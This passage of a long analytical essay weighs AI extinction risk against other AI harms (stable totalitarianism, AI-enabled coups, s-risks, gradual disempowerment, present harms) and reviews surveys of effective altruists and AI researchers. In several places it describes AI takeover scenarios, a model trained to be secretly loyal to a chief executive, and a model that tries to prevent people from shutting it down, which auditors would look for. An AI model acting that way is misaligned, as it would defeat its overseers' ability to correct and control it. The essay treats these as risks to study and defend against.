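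Tarsney finds that the case for working on the far future holds up well if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. He deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. According to the *Paper summary* of his article, the constant risk he assumes is compatible with a time of perils, because the risk could fall before his far future begins.

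The objection that effects fade over time is weaker against preventing extinction than against most attempts to shape the future because, as Hutchinson pointed out, the effects of extinction last indefinitely. Preventing extinction would also benefit people alive today and those of the next thousand years, long before the period Tarsney counts.

The objection that nobody knows which actions lower the risk is harder to answer. Safety research can be dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which Ord and others have advised against developing because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Similarly, a technique that makes AI systems more obedient might also make them more useful, leading companies to release them sooner. If a grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit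 is a tenth of what it would be if the grant were certain to help. This applies equally to benefits for people alive today, so the objection also applies to Shulman and Thornley's argument.

### Should tiny chances of vast value decide?

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or buy a one in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10³⁰ happy lives. The gamble has an expected value of 10 billion lives, so a donor who maximises expected value must choose it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this preference for tiny chances of enormous value, and many people take it as a sign that the rule is flawed.

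The objection does not apply to every small probability. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in 10,000. Any one donor is unlikely to make the difference, but that's true of most large projects. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, $1 million spent on their measures has about one chance in 400 million of preventing a catastrophe. If every donor ignored chances that small, nobody would fund a programme that as a whole has one chance in 1,000 of saving billions of people.

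But this reply only works when the programme as a whole has a reasonable chance of success and the benefits are ordinary. It gives much less support to an argument that needs the time of perils to be real, safe AI to end it, and humanity to fill the galaxy afterwards. Rethink Priorities points out that some alternatives to maximising expected value give much less weight to such long shots. A donor who adopts one of them would stop counting most of the 100v but would still count the benefits to people alive today.

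### Spend now or save?

A donor could also invest the money and leave it to people who know more about the danger. At a 3% return after inflation, $1 million grows to about $4.4 million in 50 years. By then, researchers might know which kinds of AI are dangerous and have better tools for making them safe.

Saving is useless if the danger comes before the money is spent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger comes within 50 years, and that a dollar spent now helps equally whether it comes early or late. After 50 years, the fund would have 4.4 times as much money but only a 50% chance of being spent in time, so saving is better if a dollar spent then does at least 46% as much good as a dollar spent today. If there is an 80% chance that the danger comes within 50 years, a dollar spent then would have to do about 14% more good than a dollar spent today.

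Money invested now and spent later might do much less to lower the risk than money spent now. As Cotton-Barratt argued, extra work adds less once many more people have worked on the problem, and by then AI companies may also have settled how they build their systems. Money spent now can also train researchers who go on to train others, and if that makes the field grow by more than 3% a year, it grows faster than an investment earning 3%. But a donor who can't find a promising project has little reason to spend just because the danger might be near.

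Thorstad notes that a high risk weakens the case for both saving and spending on later generations, because there may be nobody left to use the money. If the risk is high and won't fall, his model favours helping people alive now. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that speeding up economic growth may even be best, so that people get rich enough to pay for safety and leave the time of perils sooner. That could be right if the danger depends mostly on how many years people spend at risk. But if it comes from building powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it, faster growth would leave less time to prepare.

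## Should extinction rank above AI's other harms?

Preventing extinction from AI may be worth a great deal of money, but other dangers from AI compete for that money and often for the same researchers. Even if AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction this century, another danger could deserve to come first if it were more likely, worse or easier to reduce.

### Totalitarian rule without end

In Johnston's thread, one contributor suggested that totalitarian governments could entrench themselves by using language models to monitor everything people write online and to send each person tailored propaganda.

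Earlier totalitarian regimes fell because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or trouble over the succession. *Stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, describes how AI could remove all three threats. A regime with much better AI than its rivals could defeat them and spot opponents at home early. Its dictator could also give control of the army and police to an AI system that would keep pursuing his goals after his death, with digital error correction to prevent those goals from changing.

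Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that an institution run by AGI could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. This is mainly a claim about feasibility, and the chance of anyone doing it could still be small.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. If the risk is constant over that period, Caplan's estimate works out to about 0.5% per century, so the two figures are closer than they look. But Caplan counted only world governments, while 80,000 Hours also includes a dictator who entrenches himself in one great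 power.

80,000 Hours thinks such a regime could be as bad as extinction or worse, and knew of nobody working solely to prevent it. The problem is less neglected if we count related work. Organisations spend perhaps $10 million to $100 million a year on work such as protecting democracy, and some of NATO's military spending, which totalled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, arguably serves the same purpose.

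A small group might also take power in a democracy. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar describes how a company could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to its chief executive and an army might later deploy them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is reported to put the chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at 10%. That is twice the 5% assumed for extinction, but a coup may affect only one country and may not last. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power and, as of September 2025, one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

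### Suffering on a vast scale

Another contributor to the thread proposed "s-risks" (suffering risks), the possibility that AI could create more intense suffering than has ever existed, on a cosmic scale. The contributor gave no probability but argued that even a small one would outweigh extinction. They knew of only two organisations working directly on the problem, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

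A critic in the thread doubted that an AI indifferent to people's wishes would keep them alive and torture them. He thought that without a reason to expect this, the argument was a "Pascal's mugging", which cites enormous stakes to demand action on a tiny probability. The contributor replied that the victims could be other conscious minds that the AI creates, and that anyone who finds an AI-made utopia plausible should find an AI-made hell nearly as plausible.

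That reply leaves out an important difference, since many developers would be trying to build the utopia and very few the hell. The contributor's idea of a "near miss" is more persuasive because it starts with developers who mean well. They might get an AI to care about conscious experience but make a mistake about which experiences to produce. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have less reason to create minds, although another commenter suggested that it might simulate the Black Death to learn about humans.

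The contributor also said that the suffering could be infinite. If so, happiness could be infinite too, and it would be hard to say whether the total was good or bad. The case for putting s-risks first is better without infinities, and then depends on how likely a near miss is, which nobody in the thread estimated, and on how much more weight suffering deserves than happiness. For someone with a suffering-focused ethics, even a fairly low probability could be enough to put s-risks first.

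### A gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control of their future without any dictator or hostile machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

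If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. Each company replaces workers because its competitors do, and people without wages have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to produce what those people want. Voters could tax the profits from AI and share them out, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

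Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough. They give no probability of their own but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction by such a process at 50%. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

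*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted and that people who can still vote and own property won't use those powers in time. Kulveit and colleagues mention a historical parallel, the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position. The aristocrats did not starve, so the parallel supports the milder outcome better than the worse one.

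Critch's version of this danger would count as AI-caused extinction within 1,000 years, so the danger is partly a separate harm to weigh against extinction and partly a way extinction could happen.

### Harms happening now

One reason to prioritize fraud, discrimination, deepfake pornography and job losses is that AI is known to be able to cause them, and people can check whether a remedy worked. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because people have never set foot there and can't yet do anything useful about the problem.

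A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, a scale that present harms are unlikely to match. Some present harms can also be undone. A fraud victim can sometimes recover the money, and a company can retrain a hiring system that rejects women. Other harms may last much longer. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) ask whether the injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, for example, the children and grandchildren may inherit less.

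People who work on AI's other harms often complain that these harms would get more attention if powerful people talked less about the end of the world. Not all of them say that society ignores these harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threats as a diversion, promoted by some of the people who invest heavily in AI companies. She and Torres have also argued that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that speculation about future systems draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

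*Nature* argued that people should stop talking about AI doomsday. In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both extinction and AI's other harms. The question is fair, since people can easily care about both, but budgets and parliamentary time are limited.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the objection largely unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023.) Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd for AI companies to exaggerate theirs to avoid regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on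 deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

These points count against the claim that extinction talk *caused* the investment or the executives' influence. They are weaker against the charge that companies exploit such talk, because an executive can use a fear he did nothing to create, for example by arguing that only a large, careful company like his should be allowed to build advanced AI. A few bills are also too little evidence to show how much more governments would have done about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

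Even if talk of extinction benefits AI companies, that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If the chance of extinction is 5%, it might be right to move some attention to it from smaller harms. Critics would therefore have a much stronger case if they also showed that the probability is tiny.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such talk affects ordinary readers. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite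 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different kinds of harm, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

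| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests that existential threats distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result. Its coefficient and p-value give a plausible range for the effect from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop in concern therefore looks unlikely, at least straight after reading a few headlines.

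Years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

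*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also criticises wealthy countries for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring people in the global South who are already suffering.

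### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often describe this dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels mix up four separate matters:

- whether the AI systems in question exist today or would be far more advanced;
- whether the effects come soon or much later;
- how certain and well understood the effects are;
- how extreme they are.

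Each of these is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. The mortgage software uses present technology but may affect people for generations, and a dictatorship built on present-day surveillance could last for centuries. An AI takeover in 2035 would need far more capable systems than today's, but it would happen within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Sorting problems into two camps makes it easy to overlook the long-term effects of current technology, which Prunkl and Whittlestone believe researchers have neglected.

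The labels also lead people to attack views that their opponents don't hold. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

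They suggest that much of the divide comes from a tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones. Values matter too, since someone who believes we should help the worst-off first may choose to work on discrimination whatever she thinks about extinction.

### Where the priorities conflict

With money, a more likely danger does not always have the best claim to the next dollar. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance and permanent totalitarian rule a 1% chance, and that they are equally bad and equally hard to prevent. Suppose also that donors spend $200 million a year on the first and $4 million on the second. If each 1% increase in a field's resources removes the same share of its risk, an extra dollar does ten times as much good against totalitarian rule:

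(1% ÷ $4 million) ÷ (5% ÷ $200 million) = 10

The ideal division of the whole budget would still give extinction five times as much.

The assumption of equal difficulty could easily be wrong. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the concentration of power in mind for now but not work on it directly, because a clumsy plan could backfire, for instance by giving ambitious people ideas. It ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but puts AI systems seizing power for themselves first. Holden Karnofsky surveyed a range of problems in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* and also kept his main focus on misaligned AI.

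Researchers' time is limited too. Swoboda and colleagues concede that someone worried about current harms might remove biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing to stop a future system from seizing power. Progress on one danger can even worsen another. Anyone planning a coup with AI now has to worry that it will turn on him. If engineers learn to make AI reliably obedient, extinction becomes less likely, but the plotter loses a reason to hesitate. Partial success could also turn an AI that would have killed everyone into one that keeps people alive in extreme suffering, a near miss feared by people who worry about s-risks.

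The sharpest conflict is over who should have access to powerful AI. A single developer would face no pressure from competitors to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to design a pathogen. But whoever controlled that developer might be impossible to remove. Sharing access widely would make that less likely, but it would increase competitive pressure and let more people use AI to design a pathogen. Caplan feared that exaggerated doomsday worries would be used to justify a world government, which would then turn totalitarian. On his figures, this is a serious risk of some ways to prevent extinction, and any proposal for a worldwide monitoring system should take it into account.

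### Where one measure serves several

Reducing present harms may also lower the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other existential risks. For example, AI-written misinformation might make people refuse a vaccine during an engineered pandemic. This is a reason to value work on present harms somewhat more, though a donor who cares mainly about extinction could probably find a more direct way to reduce it.

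Outside testing is a better case. Suppose a law requires AI companies to let independent auditors examine a model before release. The auditors might find that the model tries to prevent people from shutting it down, or that it secretly favours the company's chief executive. An alignment audit looks for both kinds of hidden aim, so one examination protects against both an AI takeover and a coup. A second team could use the same legal access to check whether the model helps fraudsters or marks down job applicants with foreign names.

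Each team would still need its own tests and staff. Auditing models one at a time would also miss the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence even though every system does what its owner asks. They propose measuring this loss of influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

The law would also have to specify who sees the results. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials to do so. Hadshar's article suggests giving several trusted bodies, such as a legislature and auditors, access to the most capable systems. It would make sense to give several bodies access to the auditors' reports too.

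## How seriously do effective altruists take the risk?

The contributor's fourth premise contrasts outsiders' views with those of effective altruists, so it depends partly on what effective altruists believe. Leaders of the movement's work on existential risk give high probabilities of catastrophe. When ordinary members rate causes by priority, they place AI about level with global poverty on average.

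### What the leaders think

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The mean is higher than the median partly because nine people answered 70% or more.

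These estimates cover more than extinction, and the respondents were answering somewhat different questions. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after today's humans were gone.

Their figures for extinction alone could be much lower. Commenting on the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these give

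0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Greenblatt counted extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, so some of the 9% could come from extinctions after 2100 that still fall within the contributor's thousand years.

The leaders also expect advanced AI soon. The median leader gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, where AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

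The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most clearly favoured more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. This averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose more or much more. Work on making the future better if humanity survives averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger at the centre of most arguments about extinction, averaged −0.14.

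That last figure does not necessarily conflict with a 25% chance of catastrophe, because the question was about extra resources rather than which danger is greatest. One critic pointed out that the question was also ambiguous. Respondents who imagined a fixed budget had to mark something down to offset any increases, while those who imagined a growing budget could mark everything up. The average also obscures a difference between respondents who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later, who leaned clearly towards less.

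When asked which sub-fields most need significantly more resources, the leaders favoured advocacy, policy and governance. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

### How the guest list shapes the result

The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people already convinced of the danger. People who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on AI safety. The dates respondents gave for AGI probably lean early too, because someone who expects AGI in 2150 has less reason to work on its safety now.

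One critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who share an outlook, give them memos by prominent members of the group, and then report that leaders agree. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The dispute matters more for the answers about resources than for the 25% estimate, because people who work on existential risk have usually thought about its probability for years.

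A broader sample of safety researchers would not necessarily give a lower figure. Another critic listed groups that such a meeting could miss, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Including these two groups would probably have raised the average. The survey is good evidence that people at the centre of this field think a catastrophe is quite likely, but weak evidence about what a neutral group would conclude from the same arguments.

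### What ordinary members put first

Rethink Priorities runs a regular survey of the wider movement. In the 2024 edition, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. They rated each cause separately, so one person could give several causes top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
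| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | about 62% |

Poverty clearly led the first survey, in 2015, and was still the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. But when respondents in 2019 had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose poverty. According to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since they were added to the survey. Climate change, mental health and nuclear security had fallen to their lowest ratings by 2024.

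Growing belief in longtermism probably doesn't explain why effective altruists now give AI a higher priority. Between 2022 and 2024, their average agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while their rating for AI rose. Members who agreed with longtermism still tended to rate AI higher than those who didn't. One reader of the results questioned classing AI as a longtermist cause, since many members think it could be dangerous within ten years.

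Few effective altruists want the movement to spend everything on AI. In a 2023 supplementary survey, reported in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, respondents on average allocated 29.7% of the movement's resources to global health, 23.2% to AI risks and 18.7% to farm animal welfare. The 2024 survey used broader categories, and respondents allocated about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophes) and 24% to animals.

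The most involved members have priorities closer to those of the leaders. Members who called themselves highly or considerably engaged would have given 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes such as malaria. Less engaged members would have given 29.7% and 45.8%.

None of this tells us how likely members think extinction is, and "AI risks" could include a coup or mass unemployment.

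### Is survival the right target?

Some effective altruists who take AI very seriously doubt that preventing extinction should be the main aim. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users voted on whether the next person or dollar would do more good by lowering the chance of extinction than by making the future better if we survive.

MacAskill later defended the second option in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published with Forethought. He argued that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Suppose that the chance of survival is 75%, and that a future in which we survive will on average achieve 20% of the best possible value. If extinction is worth zero, the expected value is

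0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of the best possible

Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 20%. Doubling the quality of the future, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 30%. On these numbers, improving quality would gain much more than improving survival, but we also need to know which one people can change. If a million dollars could raise the chance of survival from 75% to 76% but would have no predictable effect on how good the world is in 2500, it should be spent on survival.

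Voters marked their agreement with the statement on a sliding scale. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, invited them to explain their choices, and those who did ranged from 100% disagreement to at least 79% agreement. Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they thought it more achievable. Shlegeris, at 50% agreement, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett worried about imposing today's values, since visions of the future that would have seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad now. Robi Rahman argued that new technologies may be most dangerous in their early years, so people should concentrate on surviving those years and improve the future afterwards. He acknowledged a weakness in this plan, since superintelligent AI might settle the future's values in the same few years.

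On the other side, several voters thought that preventing suffering matters most, or doubted that the future will be good. One compared how digital minds might be treated to how farm animals are treated today.

The wording makes the vote a poor measure of concern about AI. The organisers defined "our extinction" as the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI. If AI killed every human but continued to exist, "we" might count as having survived. Cotton-Barratt, who voted 86% against the statement, thought almost all existential risk from AI concerned the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. He thought this risk deserved most of the attention. William Kiely found the definition so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it. During the week, Tremlett suggested counting human deaths as "our extinction" if the surviving AI had no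 moral value, but Cotton-Barratt objected that people disagree about what has moral value.

*jackva's quick takes* argued that the debate was not worth having, because few projects predictably prevent extinction without also preventing other losses, or the reverse, and so settling the question would change little. It added that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other losses could make the movement look out of touch to almost everyone else who is trying to do good. The first objection seems right for much of the work on AI, since a safety technique that stops a system from killing people may also stop it from ruling them badly.

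### Where the money and careers go

The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), pays for work on AI safety, global health, pandemics and farm animals. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, so its budget reflects the judgement of a few people more than the preferences of the members whom Rethink Priorities surveys.

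Much more money may come from the rising value of AI companies. In a 2025 essay on effective altruism's role as AI advances, MacAskill expected this rise to leave hundreds of people with very large sums to donate, totaling billions of dollars. Leaders who wrote memos for the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety was already short of talented people, not funding.

In 2025, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours also shifted its main effort to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. MacAskill noticed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses. He also wrote that someone starting in technical safety research at some companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares. A person may therefore take such a job without making extinction risk their priority, so the size of the field is an unreliable guide to how many people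 believe in the danger.

MacAskill described two common reactions to the growth of AI safety. Some people now see effective altruism as a legacy movement that can fade away, and others want it to return to global health, animals and effective giving. He rejected both and proposed that the movement take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. His agenda went well beyond preventing takeover or extinction, and included AI welfare and rights, AI-driven persuasion, coups, preserving democracy and governing space. He thought the other AI-related causes together matter at least as much as technical alignment (the work of giving AI the aims its developers intend) and biological risk.

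He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time. He wanted work on global health, animal welfare and AI safety to continue, and admitted that the newer fields did not yet have enough organisations to employ many people. He also conceded that his argument might seem very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. Some people with much higher estimates than his nevertheless agreed with him to varying degrees.

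Other members think extinction gets too much attention. In Tremlett's thread, Kenneth Diao argued that preventing extinction is less neglected than preventing suffering, because many rich and influential people already worry about it. He cited an estimate that advocates for farmed animals receive less than $200 million a year worldwide. By contrast, Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years at over 50% unless people intervene, and thought that many who voted against him would change their minds if they accepted that estimate. This disagreement makes it hard to identify a single effective altruist view of the risk.

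### Could joining the movement raise people's estimates?

Selection can produce high estimates in a group even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument that AI could cause extinction. Of these, 800 put the chance at 1%, 150 at 10% and 50 at 40%, for an average of 4.3%. Suppose also that the more worried people are, the more likely they are to work on the problem: 1% of the first group do so, 10% of the second and 40% of the third. The new field then has 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 people, and their average estimate is

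(8 × 1% + 15 × 10% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 43 ≈ 22%

That is five times the average of everyone who heard the argument, and no one has changed their mind.

Deference is a different problem. If members adopt the estimates of a few respected people, a survey of 59 leaders contains much less information than 59 separate judgements. When the errors of every two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average of

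n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 59 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Deference makes the average less reliable but doesn't by itself make it too high. It does so if the people whom others copy became prominent partly by warning of danger, or if doubters grow tired of arguing and leave.

Effective altruists tend to disagree that their movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and those who rate AI risks highly disagree more. This may show independent thinking, though people who ignore outside experts can still defer to friends. On average, respondents somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from other effective altruists who favour different causes.

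Effective altruists can reply that people join because they find the arguments sound. Cancer researchers are probably more worried about tobacco than smokers are, and we don't dismiss their concern because they chose to study cancer. Selection also affects outsiders. Someone who finds talk of AI extinction silly will rarely spend a month examining the arguments, so an outsider's low estimate may reflect little study of the question.

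The history of the movement gives this reply some support. Many early members joined through an interest in global poverty, and in Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, or about 23% of the whole sample. These people did not join because they already put such risks first, so their views can't be explained by who chose to join. Good arguments could have persuaded them, but so could spending years among people who believed the conclusion. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen people from inside and outside the movement to study the best arguments on both sides, and record whose estimates changed.

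## What do AI researchers and forecasters outside the movement think?

A survey of AI researchers avoids much of the selection that makes the 25% median among AI safety leaders hard to interpret, because most AI researchers did not choose their profession out of fear of extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

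### From 5% to 10%

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes AI Impacts' first survey, which was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 352 respondents gave probabilities for five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The median probability was 20% for an "extremely good" effect and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, with human extinction given as an example of the latter. Half of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct. Many researchers therefore seem to have thought catastrophe was possible while doubting the argument for an intelligence explosion, the best-known route to it.

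AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that 738 researchers still gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. Grace noted that Zhang and colleagues had found 2% with a similar question. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reported a 2019 survey of 296 conference researchers.

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, up from two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers. The median was again 5%, both for an "extremely bad" effect and for the more direct question about extinction or disempowerment that had a median answer of 10% the following year.

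In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at the six venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Among those who answered any version of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

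The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents gave them long before the Hugging Face attack, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Why the median and mean differ

The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. To see how this can happen, suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is about 16%, and more than half of it comes from the 80% answer. If one researcher changes their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only about half a percentage point.

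Something similar probably happened in the real surveys, because people tend to give round numbers. In 2024, 51% of answers were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, probably back to 5%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become much more worried.

Whether to use the mean or the median depends partly on how much we trust extreme answers. In 2023, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). If we think each respondent is equally likely to be right, we should use the mean, because even a small chance that the pessimists are right adds to the risk. If we suspect that many of the highest answers are careless, the median is safer because it doesn't depend on how extreme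 they are.

### Did a 100-year limit matter?

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. About half saw the first, and about a quarter saw each of the others.

- What is the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? The median was 5%.
- What is the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause it? The median was 10%.
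- What is the chance that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? The median, as IFLScience reported, was again 5%.

The first answer should be at least as high as the third, since a longer period can't lower the probability. The equal medians could mean that researchers think nearly all the danger will come within a century. That would make sense if they expect high-level machine intelligence by mid-century and think the danger will come soon after. A modest difference might also not show up in the medians because so many people choose the same round numbers.

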